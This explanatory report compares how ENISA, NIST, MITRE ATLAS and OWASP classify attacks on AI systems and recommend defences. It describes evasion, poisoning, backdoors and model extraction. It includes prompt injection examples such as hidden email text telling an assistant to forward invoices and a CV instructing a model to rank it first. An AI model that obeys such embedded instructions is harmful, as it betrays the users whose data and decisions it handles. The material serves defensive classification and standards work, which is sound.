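# ENISA's AI security work compared with NIST, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP

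## What are ENISA, NIST, MITRE and OWASP, and what has each published on AI security?

AI security is the protection of AI systems against people who try to deceive, corrupt or copy them. It grew out of ordinary computer security but has problems of its own. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so an attacker can target the data as well as the software. The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the MITRE Corporation and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) have all written reference works on AI security, and these overlap a good deal.

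Some of these works are mainly threat taxonomies, which classify the ways a system can fail or be attacked. Others focus on security controls, the technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit a threat. Several refer to the machine-learning life cycle, which runs from data collection through training to deployment and monitoring.

### The four bodies

ENISA is an agency of the European Union, set up in 2004 and strengthened by the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. It contributes to EU policy, works on certification schemes for digital products, and cooperates with member states and EU institutions. It advises and coordinates, while national authorities do most of the enforcement of EU cybersecurity law. ENISA's first large report on AI security, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), opens with a notice that the text gives the agency's views and should not be taken as a legal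 act. ENISA wrote the report for policymakers, technical staff who assess risks, and the committees that draft standards.

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. It develops measurements, standards and guidelines but is not a regulator. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce a framework for managing AI risks. According to NIST's roadmap for the framework, however, the aim was a voluntary resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems.

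MITRE is a private non-profit company in the United States that works mainly for the federal government. It manages federally funded research and development centres, which work for government agencies under long-term contracts. It also gives away much of its security work. Security teams around the world know it for ATT&CK, a free catalogue of the methods that real intruders use against computer networks.

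OWASP, the least official of the four, is a volunteer community backed by a non-profit foundation, and anyone may join its projects. It began in 2001 with website security, and until 2023 the W in its name stood for "Web". *A multilayer framework for good cybersecurity practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), a report for ENISA, still used the old name when it listed OWASP among the bodies working on AI standards. OWASP is best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications, and its AI work takes a similar approach.

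None of the four can order a company to secure its models or fine it for failing to. Their documents are binding only when a legislator, a customer writing a contract, or someone else with authority adopts them.

### The basic attacks

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) defines three of the basic attacks on machine learning and gives an everyday example of each.

In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a trained model give the wrong output by altering its input, not the model itself. The attacker looks for a small change to the input that produces a large change in the output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. ENISA compares evasion to an optical illusion and gives the example of a self-driving car that brakes suddenly because someone has projected images onto a house beside the road.

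Poisoning usually happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model to make the model misbehave in a chosen way. For example, if enough training pictures of dogs are labelled as cats, an image-recognition system will learn to classify dogs as cats. The owner would probably notice that, but a backdoor is harder to find. An attacker could alter a door camera's training pictures so that it associates one particular pair of glasses with permission to enter. The camera might correctly turn strangers away for years and still open the door for anyone wearing those glasses.

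An oracle attack is ENISA's name for querying a model repeatedly to learn about the model or its training data. The attacker may need no more access than an ordinary customer has. Two forms matter most:

- In **model extraction** the attacker wants the model. A rival firm could send a paid translation service a very large number of sentences, collect the answers, and train a cheap imitation on them.
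- In **membership inference** the attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often respond with more confidence to examples on which they were trained, and that difference can give a record away. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the set has learned the neighbour's diagnosis.

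ENISA also points out that an attacker may use such queries to learn enough about a model to evade or poison it later.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to separate what it should obey from what it should only read. A shopper who tells a store's chatbot to forget its rules and grant a refund is attempting direct injection. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material that the model reads. For example, a woman might ask her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email when one message contains white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward her invoices to a stranger. She can't see the instruction, but the assistant may follow it if it has permission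 to send mail.

ENISA's 2021 report does not list prompt injection among its six main threats. The agency published it almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few companies had a language model that took instructions from the public. The age of each document therefore matters in any comparison.

### Security of AI, AI for security, and malicious use

In its 2020 report, ENISA divided AI and cybersecurity into three areas. The first, cybersecurity for AI, concerns weaknesses in AI systems themselves, such as poisoned data, manipulated models and insecure computing infrastructure. The second, AI to support cybersecurity, includes using models to scan email or analyse malicious software. The third, malicious use of AI, includes using it to crack passwords, run fake social-media accounts or write more persuasive fraudulent messages.

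The division is useful but imprecise. ENISA put attacks that use AI to improve older methods in the third part, as expected, but it also put attacks "focused on subverting existing AI systems" there, and those seem to fit the first part just as well. The first part covers more than attack and defence, because ENISA included natural changes in the data that degrade a model's performance without any attacker.

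ENISA began with the security of AI, reasoning that an AI system must itself be secure before anyone can rely on it, especially to defend other systems. It focused on machine learning and left ethics aside. The ENISA Advisory Group (2025), a panel of outside experts that advises the agency, reused the 2020 report's three-way division in its June 2025 opinion on AI. The comparison with NIST, MITRE and OWASP mainly concerns the security of AI, because that is where the four bodies' documents overlap.

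### The documents and their editions

The main documents are of different kinds, and a reader who treats them as rival versions of one text will misjudge all of them.

| Document | Kind | First published | Edition and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA, 2020 threat landscape | Survey of threats | December 2020 | Final |
| ENISA, 2021 algorithms report | Survey of threats, with controls | December 2021 | Final |
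| ENISA, 2023 multilayer framework | Guide to good practice | June 2023 | Final |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Terminology | January 2024 | 2025 edition final; 2026 edition in draft |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) | Management process | January 2023 | Version 1.0; living document under revision |
| MITRE, Adversarial ML Threat Matrix | Catalogue of attacker behaviour | October 2020 | Replaced by ATLAS |
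| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of attacker behaviour | June 2021 | Living document |
| OWASP machine-learning list | Ranked awareness list | 2023 | Draft |
| OWASP list for large language models | Ranked awareness list | August 2023 | 2025 edition, released November 2024 |
| OWASP list for AI agents | Ranked awareness list | December 2025 | 2026 edition |

**ENISA.** The three ENISA reports form a series. The 2020 threat landscape, which ENISA dates to 15 December of that year, describes what there is to protect in an AI system, who might attack it and how. ENISA chose to borrow terms from others, including NIST and MITRE, rather than coin new ones. The 2021 algorithms report is narrower and more practical. ENISA reviewed more than 200 documents for it, about half of them on security, sorted 40 common algorithms by type, and matched threats to weaknesses and weaknesses to controls. ENISA intended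 the report for project teams as well as authorities.

By 2023 the European Commission had proposed its AI Act, which would require makers of high-risk systems to meet cybersecurity requirements with the help of technical standards, but the standards were not ready. Polemi and Praça expected that they would still not be ready when the law took effect, so they offered a collection of good practices to use in the meantime. They acknowledged that ENISA's first two reports did not fully cover the AI life cycle from concept to retirement, the infrastructure around a model, or its supply chain. Their framework has three layers, one for general cybersecurity, one for AI and one for particular sectors such as health or energy. Its intended users include the national authorities that supervise the field.

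The European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity* also mentions ENISA studies of medical imaging and of forecasting demand on electricity grids, an analysis of standards, and a study of research needs. But the three main reports contain the agency's general account of threats and controls. All three predate the final AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

**NIST** revises its attack taxonomy much more often. The taxonomy began as a 2019 draft, which ENISA cited in its 2020 report. Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats* dates the first full edition to 4 January 2024 and the second to 24 March 2025. The second edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is the latest final version. It defines terms and aims to get researchers, standards writers and companies to use them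 the same way. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry on *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary and that NIST designed it to inform later standards.

New editions are frequent because the field moves quickly. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, its lead author, Vassilev, said that a search of one preprint archive had found more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning since 2021. Vassilev said the additions to that edition included AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks rather than only answer questions), supply chain attacks, and an index that lets others refer precisely to a single attack or defence. Vassilev expected companies to build compliance-checking products on the index.

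On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft third edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), which is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and the defences against them, and has added a separate index for those attacks. Until NIST finishes this edition, the March 2025 edition remains the settled version to cite.

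The draft uses the term "SI systems" to mean AI systems. *AI by any other name* (Dickey, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to write "superintelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", while the legal definitions stay the same for now. The new terms are not used consistently. NIST's main page on AI, for example, is now titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework by its old name.

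Unlike the taxonomy, that framework, the AI RMF, sets out a process for organisations to manage the risks of their AI systems, of which security is only one. Version 1.0 dates from January 2023. NIST says that it reviews the framework regularly and that a revision is in progress. The revision is partly a response to a White House instruction in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those topics don't concern protecting models against attack, so the instruction alone should not much change the comparison with ENISA.

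**MITRE.** MITRE began publishing on AI security in October 2020, when it released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with Microsoft and other partners. The matrix applied the layout of ATT&CK to machine learning. ENISA's first report on AI security, published that December, cited it among the sources for its terms. In 2021 MITRE turned the matrix into ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public knowledge base of attackers' tactics (what they are trying to achieve at each step), their techniques (how they go about it) and case studies. MITRE adds to ATLAS as new attacks are found, so citations of it need a version or a date of access.

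OWASP's lists are the shortest of these documents and probably the easiest for a busy developer to use. Volunteers choose ten risks, rank them and explain each one briefly. The lists are meant to raise awareness, and a risk's place on them reflects the contributors' judgement more than data on how often attacks occur. The 2023 machine-learning list, issued as a draft, covers older attacks such as poisoning and model theft. The list for applications built on large language models came out the same year, as companies were rushing to add chatbots to their products, and has always ranked prompt injection first. OWASP added a list for AI agents in December 2025, eleven months before NIST published its own draft on the subject.

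## How do the four classify attacks on AI systems?

The four bodies can put the same attack under quite different headings because they start from different things. ENISA starts from the system and what its owner has to protect, while NIST starts from the attacker. MITRE follows an attack from its first step to its last, and OWASP ranks the risks its contributors think are most serious.

| Scheme | Organised by | Size | Includes accidents? |
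|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA, 2020 threat landscape | Assets and life-cycle stages | 8 categories, 74 threats | Yes |
| ENISA, 2021 algorithms report | Type of threat, marked against life-cycle stages | 6 threats, 7 sub-threats | Yes |
| NIST attack taxonomy, 2025 edition | Type of AI system, then the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge | 23 numbered attacks | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Steps of an attack | 14 tactics, 52 techniques and 39 sub-techniques, as counted by Foundjem and colleagues (2025) | No |
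| OWASP machine-learning list | Rank | 10 risks | No |
| OWASP list for large language models | Rank | 10 risks | Some |

### ENISA's two lists

For its 2020 threat landscape, ENISA identified the assets to protect and sorted them into six groups: data, models, actors (the people and organisations involved), processes, environment and tools, and artefacts such as access lists and governance policies. It also divided the life of an AI system into 12 stages, from defining a business goal to assessing what the finished model does for the business. ENISA then looked for ways each asset could fail.

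ENISA lists 74 threats in eight categories. It took the categories from its existing taxonomy of general cyber threats, which is why they include natural disasters. Three categories cover hostile acts: nefarious activity, eavesdropping or hijacking, and physical attacks. The others are unintentional damage, failures or malfunctions, outages, disasters and legal problems. For each threat, ENISA names the assets affected and says whether the threat harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Some threats appear twice, because carelessness can have the same effect as an attack. For example, wrong labels on training data count both as sabotage and as an accident.

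The list is broad but not very precise. ENISA's entry for data poisoning lists processes, tools and the model as affected assets but omits the data. The agency also applies the term "elevation of privilege", which in ordinary computer security means gaining access rights one should not have, to attacks such as membership inference. A year later, it classed these as oracle attacks. The list also includes vendor lock-in (dependence on a single supplier), which ENISA concedes may not be a cybersecurity threat.

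The 2021 algorithms report has a much shorter list. ENISA started from the 2020 threats, added to them from its literature review, and consulted its expert working group. It settled on six threats:

- evasion;
- oracle attacks;
- poisoning;
- model or data disclosure, which covers leaks of any kind;
- compromise of the application's components, such as an open-source library;
- failure or malfunction of the application.

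These threats have seven sub-threats. Evasion has one, for adversarial examples built with inside knowledge of the model, and poisoning has one, for altered labels. Disclosure has two, for leaks of data and leaks of the model. Failure or malfunction has three: human error, denial of service caused by unsuitable or malicious input, and security incidents that a project team does not report.

ENISA lists which of ten life-cycle stages, from data collection to monitoring, each threat applies to. Evasion and oracle attacks appear only at the last stage, when the model is in use. Poisoning appears at eight stages and disclosure at all ten. ENISA ties threats less closely to the 40 algorithms, which it sorted by how they learn and what data they take, though a few threats depend on that sorting. For instance, an attacker can alter labels only in supervised learning, because other methods have no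 labels. ENISA also observes that classification algorithms have the most known vulnerabilities, which it attributes to their popularity.

The report leaves out threats to supporting infrastructure, such as the servers a model runs on. ENISA doesn't apply this exclusion strictly, since its example of a malfunction is an application that keeps going offline because its outside host's service is too poor.

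ENISA includes threats that a pure attack taxonomy omits, and the clearest examples are human error and unreported incidents. Neither needs an attacker, although failing to report an incident may well help one. In ENISA's example of human error, people use a model for a purpose its makers never foresaw because nobody had documented the model properly. In an unreported incident, staff don't tell the security team about a problem even though company policy requires them to.

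### How NIST describes an attacker

Vassilev and colleagues first divide AI systems into predictive systems, which classify things or forecast values, and generative systems, which produce new material such as text. They then classify each attack by the stage at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

NIST classifies attacks on predictive systems by three attacker goals. An availability attack stops other people from using the system reliably. An integrity attack makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. Security specialists would usually call this last type a breach of confidentiality, but NIST follows machine-learning researchers in calling it a privacy attack.

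Capability means what the attacker can control or reach. NIST distinguishes six capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the inputs at the time of use, control of the source code, query access to the model, and "label limit", meaning whether the attacker can change the labels on training examples. The attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the system in a white-box attack to little or nothing in a black-box attack.

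These distinctions let a security team rule things out. Suppose that a bank lets customers query a credit model but shows them nothing else, and that no customer can influence its training data. Poisoning by a customer is then impossible. The team still has to consider black-box evasion, most of the privacy attacks, and energy-latency attacks, in which specially built inputs make the model use far more computing time than normal. (ENISA calls such an input a "sponge example" and files it under failure or malfunction.)

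For generative systems, NIST adds misuse as a goal, which covers attempts to get around the limits a developer has placed on a model. One attack can serve several goals, so the index can list it several times under the same number. Prompt injection, for example, is NISTAML.018 under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. NIST reported an error on the index's first page in June 2025, so people who cite these numbers should check for corrections.

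NIST's classification excludes flaws that cause trouble without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. It also excludes conventional attacks on the computers that host a model, which NIST leaves to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

### The steps of an attack in ATLAS

MITRE organizes ATLAS as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, and the columns roughly follow the order of an attack, from reconnaissance to theft of information and final impact. Each column lists the techniques that serve its tactic, most with a description and examples. Separate case studies describe whole attacks step by step, including both real incidents and exercises by researchers.

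*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon et al., 2025) uses a version of MITRE ATLAS with 14 tactics, 52 techniques and 39 sub-techniques. MITRE has since added more, many of them for AI agents.

The columns of ATLAS are tactics, not life-cycle stages, though the two are easy to confuse. Foundjem and colleagues compared 13 tactics with seven phases of machine learning. They linked reconnaissance and impact to every phase, and 11 of the 13 tactics to both testing and inference, the phase in which a model answers real inputs. They linked only three tactics to monitoring, but ENISA puts evasion and oracle attacks at that stage alone. This apparent contradiction arises because ENISA's ten stages don't include a separate one for inference. Anyone translating between the schemes has to check what each stage covers, even where the names match.

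### OWASP's ranked risks

OWASP's 2023 machine-learning list contains ten risks: input manipulation, data poisoning, model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs), membership inference, model theft, supply chain attacks, transfer learning attacks, model skewing, output integrity attacks and model poisoning. For each risk, OWASP scores a sample scenario on how easy the attack is to carry out, how easy it is to detect and how much technical damage it does. The scores are judgements about that scenario, so a company with a different system could reasonably rank the ten risks differently.

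For OWASP's first list on large language models, more than 125 active contributors wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten through several rounds of voting. The current edition lists, in order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain, data and model poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store documents for a model to search), misinformation, and unbounded consumption.

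Several of the risks OWASP lists are not attacks. A model can produce misinformation without an attacker, and excessive agency is a design mistake in which a developer gives a model more permissions or independence than its task needs. OWASP's scope therefore falls between ENISA's and NIST's. It covers problems in an application regardless of who causes them, but not disasters or supplier contracts.

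### Poisoned training data in each scheme

Poisoning fits into all the schemes. Foundjem and colleagues give the example of a spam filter whose training data includes spam labelled as legitimate mail, so the finished filter lets spam through.

In ENISA's 2020 landscape, about a dozen entries concern tampering with data, and at least three fit this case: data poisoning, label manipulation and manipulation of labelled data. An analyst would have to pick one or record all three. ENISA's 2021 table is easier to use here because it lists label modification as a sub-threat of poisoning.

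To classify the attack under the NIST taxonomy, an analyst needs to know more about it. The attacker controls training data, including labels, so the "clean-label" entries don't apply. Beyond that, the answer depends on the goal:

- If the attacker wants to make the filter useless for everyone, this is data poisoning under availability.
- If the attacker wants a few particular messages to get through, it is targeted poisoning under integrity.
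- If the attacker has taught the filter to accept any message containing a secret phrase, it is backdoor poisoning. This requires control of the later messages as well as the training data.

An investigator who has only just found the mislabelled emails may not know which of these is right.

MITRE places the ATLAS technique Poison Training Data under both resource development and persistence. In one case study, someone uploaded many altered copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files. Security tools classified the copies as the same family even though some would not run. According to Foundjem and colleagues, the attacker acquired tools, crafted the data, gained access and then established persistence. MITRE lists crafting the data under a tactic late in the matrix, so even this short attack did not follow the order of the columns.

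The spam case falls under data poisoning, the second risk on OWASP's machine-learning list. It might also fall under model skewing, the eighth, if the attacker sent the filter false feedback. OWASP's list for language models combines data and model poisoning as its fourth risk, so there is no need to choose between the two.

### Does an instruction hidden in a document count as evasion?

Suppose a recruiter asks a language model to rank job applications, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden sentence telling the model to rank it first. The NIST taxonomy classifies this as indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), with an integrity violation as the attacker's goal. If the sentence told the model to reveal the other applicants' details, the goal would be a privacy violation, but the identifier would be the same. MITRE ATLAS lists prompt injection as a technique and indirect prompt injection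 as a sub-technique. OWASP covers both direct and indirect injection in the first entry of its language-model list, and the attack also fits goal hijacking, the first risk on its list for agents.

ENISA's 2021 table has no such entry. The nearest is evasion, which would fit under a loose definition, because the attacker gets a bad answer by changing an input without changing the trained model.

ENISA's definition is narrower, however, because it requires "small perturbations leading to large modification" of the output. A hidden sentence may be small compared with a whole CV, but the attack doesn't depend on its size, since a full page of instructions could work just as well. Adversarial examples also work by making a classifier mistake one thing for another, whereas the language model interprets the applicant's sentence correctly and follows it.

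ENISA's 2020 landscape uses a slightly different test, describing adversarial examples as containing changes "imperceptible to the human eye". Instructions in white text on a white page would meet this test, but they don't need to be hidden to work, because a visible instruction in an email footer can have the same effect on a model that reads it.

The weaknesses that ENISA lists under evasion include a lack of training on adversarial examples, the use of a widely known model that an attacker can study, and a failure to detect abnormal inputs. Only the last has much to do with the recruiter's problem, which is that the model cannot reliably separate the recruiter's request from an applicant's text.

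Evasion is an even worse fit when a hidden instruction causes an action. If the instruction makes an assistant send files to a stranger, ENISA's table covers the harm under data disclosure but has no proper category for the method. Evasion can therefore cover the simplest cases, such as the rigged ranking, but classifying every hidden instruction as evasion would obscure how the attack works. NIST also separates hidden instructions from evasion, which it lists only for predictive systems.

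### How complete are the lists?

Few published studies test coverage, and the largest in this report is the December 2025 study by Foundjem and colleagues. They gathered 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports on harm involving AI) and 55 from research papers. To find the threats in research papers, they randomly sampled 300 papers from 4,820 search results and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract attack methods, vulnerabilities and life-cycle stages.

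They then looked for attacks missing from ATLAS's case studies and found 26, coincidentally the same number they had taken from ATLAS. Twelve were the incidents from the database, and 14 came from the well-known papers they had started their search with.

Much of this gap comes from cases that are not attacks on AI systems. One of the 12 incidents is the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, in which the thief exploited a flaw in ordinary program code. In another, criminals cloned a company director's voice to rob a bank, so they used AI but did not attack it. The 14 papers include one that proposed a defence and the one that introduced generative adversarial networks, a way of training models to produce realistic data, and neither is an attack that MITRE has overlooked.

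The researchers also described the 26 cases almost entirely with technique names that MITRE already used. The test therefore shows that ATLAS would benefit from more examples, but it is much weaker evidence that categories are missing. The study also reports that ATLAS lacks some newer methods, such as automated jailbreaking (using software to find prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), and these are better evidence of a gap.

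Foundjem and colleagues did not test ENISA's lists, but part of their work makes a rough test possible. They describe six families of attack on large language models. Four of them fit ENISA's 2021 table without much strain:

- Model extraction and the reconstruction of training data are both oracle attacks.
- Tampering with the human feedback used to train a model is poisoning.
- Recovering training data from intercepted model updates is data disclosure.

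The two attacks that don't fit ENISA's table are prompt injection and the abuse of an agent's tools, in which an attacker gets a model to pass harmful commands to other software. Both became prominent after ENISA wrote the table. It is still useful for classifying attacks on training data and attempts to learn about a model, but it is little help with attacks that work by giving a model instructions.

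### Broad lists and narrow lists

The best argument for ENISA's approach is that a system's owner has to deal with a failure whatever its cause. Mislabelled data does the same damage whether someone mislabelled it deliberately or by mistake, and at first nobody may know which. A list based on assets also helps an organisation assign an owner to each asset, which ENISA gives as one purpose of its life-cycle model.

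Flaws in the software that AI developers use provide some evidence for a broad classification of attacks. Foundjem and colleagues examined more than 800 public machine-learning projects and found reported vulnerabilities in 86. The most common kind was denial of service, with 951 occurrences, and improper input validation and memory errors were also frequent. These are old problems in ordinary software. They fit under compromised components in ENISA's 2021 table, while NIST leaves most of them to other taxonomies. However, the figures count reported flaws rather than attacks, and the project with the most flaws was a collection of programming tutorials, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone exploits such flaws in a working AI system.

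The breadth of ENISA's list makes it harder to use. Its 74 threats overlap, and the agency does not rank them by likelihood, so a small company would struggle to know where to begin. Security teams also can't test for some of the threats, such as weak requirements analysis, the way they can test whether a model can be poisoned or its training data extracted.

A narrow, attacker-based scheme is much better for that kind of work. A tester can use NIST's attacker capabilities to decide what access to assume, and ATLAS to work out what an intruder might try next. Such schemes are also easier to update, because a new attack needs only a new entry, not a new survey of everything an organisation owns. But a company that relied on them alone could test its model thoroughly and still have no plan for an employee who corrupts a dataset by mistake, or for a team that notices the problem and doesn't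 report it.

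## What defences does each recommend, and which of them carry legal weight?

ENISA, MITRE and OWASP list specific measures, such as removing suspicious images from a training set, while NIST's best-known framework describes how an organisation should manage AI risk. Almost all of this advice is voluntary. The binding rule in the EU is Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist attack but leaves the technical detail to standards that are behind schedule.

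### From threat to control in ENISA's 2021 report

For each threat, ENISA's 2021 algorithms report lists the weaknesses that let it succeed and assigns one or more security controls to each weakness. It lists eleven for poisoning. One is that nobody checks the training data for poisoned samples, and the matching control is to remove suspicious samples. Another is poor management of access rights, which ENISA would fix by giving each person only the access their role requires.

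This helps a project team see why it needs a control and which controls it can skip because its system lacks the weakness they address. It also shows which controls address several threats, such as role-based access, which appears under poisoning, oracle attacks, disclosure, compromised components and human error.

ENISA arrives at 37 controls in three groups:

| Group | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
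| Organisational | 11 | Role-based access, documentation, incident response |
| Technical | 10 | Risk analysis, checks on open-source components, checks on training data |
| Specific to machine learning | 16 | Training on adversarial examples, testing a finished model for poisoning |

ENISA included conventional security controls because an AI application also faces all the ordinary attacks on software. It took its examples of these controls from ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, the international standards for managing information security, and from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls written for US federal agencies.

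Some controls don't fit the names of their groups. ENISA classes cleaning the training data as "technical", although the methods come from machine-learning research, and classes staff awareness training as specific to machine learning. It names several methods for cleaning data, including RONI ("reject on negative impact"), which discards samples that make the model worse, but gives no examples for four other controls.

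ENISA admits that researchers have not validated the machine-learning controls in depth and that there is no standard for implementing them. It also warns that attackers who adapt can bypass some of them. One control it suggests against evasion is defensive distillation, which trains a neural network on the softened outputs of another, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already shown in 2016 that attackers could defeat it.

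Some controls also make the model worse or slower. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result, can greatly reduce a model's performance. STRIP, a test for backdoors, alters the inputs and checks how the predictions change, but ENISA notes that it may be too slow for large datasets. Making a model easier to explain helps auditors, but it can also help attackers build adversarial examples. ENISA recommends choosing controls according to the risks of each application and calls for common benchmarks for comparing them.

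### The three layers of the 2023 framework

The 2023 multilayer framework adds few new defences for models. Polemi and Praça mainly set out where to start and what to add:

- **Layer I** is ordinary cybersecurity for the networks, servers and people around an AI system. It includes risk management, certification and compliance with EU law.
- **Layer II** covers what is particular to AI, including its life cycle, its threats and the controls against them. Risk assessment here has to continue throughout the system's life and take in social harms such as bias.
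- **Layer III** adds practices for a particular sector, such as health or energy.

For Layer II, Polemi and Praça summarise the controls from ENISA's 2021 report, take much of their account of trustworthy AI from NIST's AI RMF, and list ATLAS as a useful tool. They recommend that organisations follow the AI RMF.

Some evidence supports starting with Layer I. Polemi and Praça cite a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning in industry. Most of the attacks they reported concerned ordinary infrastructure. Only 2.1% reported evasion and 1.4% poisoning. The survey probably undercounts poisoning, because a company can use a poisoned model for years without knowing it.

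### NIST's framework, overlays and profile

The AI RMF has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture. "Map" means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "Manage" means deciding what to do about them and with what resources. NIST divides the functions into 72 desired outcomes. One is that the organisation has evaluated and documented the system's security and resilience, but NIST doesn't say which test to run or which control to install.

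NIST is now writing more specific guidance in the form of overlays, which are selections of controls from SP 800-53 adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. Until October 2026, the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems.

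The most detailed document so far is an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. NIST starts with the attacks in its taxonomy, finds the SP 800-53 controls that counter them, and adds advice for AI. It plans to label each control with the number of the attack it addresses. This method resembles ENISA's from 2021 but skips the middle step of listing weaknesses. However, NIST assumes that the organisation already has a security programme and has applied the standard NIST controls for moderate-impact systems, so a small clinic with neither would need to do a lot of work before using the overlay.

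NIST planned to publish a full draft of this overlay by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October, the January outline was still the newest document listed, so the work appears to be behind schedule.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, published on 16 December 2025, covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. ENISA divided the field in much the same way in 2020. Seven of the draft's nine authors work for MITRE, so NIST's work here is not fully separate from MITRE's.

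The Profile is not final either. NIST discussed it at the January workshop, where participants raised concerns, including about its stability over time. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May and is still reviewing comments, according to *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's page under its new name.

### Mitigations in the NIST taxonomy, ATLAS and OWASP

For specific techniques, the NIST attack taxonomy is more useful to a security team than the AI RMF. It sets out mitigations for each type of attack and discusses their limits. Against poisoning meant to ruin a model's general performance, NIST describes cleaning the data and using training methods that tolerate some bad samples. It is less optimistic about stopping poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases, where it relies on ordinary protections such as access control, records of where data came from, and checks that nobody has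 altered it.

MITRE links mitigations to the techniques in ATLAS. The mitigations for Poison Training Data include cleaning the data, restricting access to it and recording its provenance. The entries are brief and usually leave the reader to work out the details, but a team can go straight from a technique it fears to a list of possible responses.

OWASP's top-ten lists are similar, with a few prevention tips under each risk. Its AI Exchange is a separate, much longer guide to AI threats and controls. It is free online, and volunteers keep updating it. For many controls, it cites the relevant ISO standards and explains what they leave out. Of OWASP's publications, the AI Exchange is the closest match for ENISA's 2021 report.

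### What would each have a hospital do?

Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours in chest scans. Its own radiologists label some of the training images, and an outside firm labels the rest. Someone at the firm could mark scans with tumours as healthy, either deliberately or by mistake.

| Source | Advice against poisoning |
|---|---|
| ENISA, 2021 | Assess whether the firm can be trusted; look for suspicious samples; test the finished model before use and regularly afterwards |
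| Polemi and Praça | Secure the hospital's systems first; clean and enlarge the training data; add health-sector practices |
| AI RMF | Assign responsibility for the supplier; record the outsourced labels as a risk; test for it and decide how to treat it |
| NIST, draft overlay | Track provenance; accept data only from trusted sources and in approved formats; limit access |
| Megas and colleagues, draft Profile | Bring the model and its data into the hospital's existing cybersecurity programme |
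| NIST attack taxonomy | Clean the data; use training methods that tolerate bad samples; check the model for backdoors |
| ATLAS | Clean the data; restrict who can change it; record where it came from |
| OWASP machine-learning list | Have several people label the data and compare their answers; keep training data separate from live data |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Control data quality; vet suppliers; protect the development environment |

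OWASP's suggestion of using several labellers is the most useful for this hospital. If two people disagree about a scan, a radiologist can look at it, whether the wrong label was malicious or accidental. Checking every image twice would be expensive, but the hospital could check a random sample.

ENISA rightly lists unreliable sources of labels as a weakness and tells the owner to ask whether the contributors deserve trust, but it is less helpful on how to find out. Its example is to keep an inventory of connections to external systems, which would not reveal wrong labels. Polemi and Praça's short passage on poisoning doesn't mention who supplies the labels.

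Some of the other advice could do harm. Enlarging the training set dilutes bad labels only if the new labels are better, so buying more data from the same firm might make things worse. ENISA warns about unreliable sources and adds that a bigger dataset is less effective against backdoors. In medicine, automatic cleaning could also remove scans of rare tumours, because they can look like suspicious samples. The hospital should therefore keep a set of scans labelled by its own radiologists and test the model on them before anyone relies on it.

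### What does Article 15 require?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider (the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name) must take measures against:

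- poisoning of training data;
- poisoning of pre-trained components;
- adversarial examples;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

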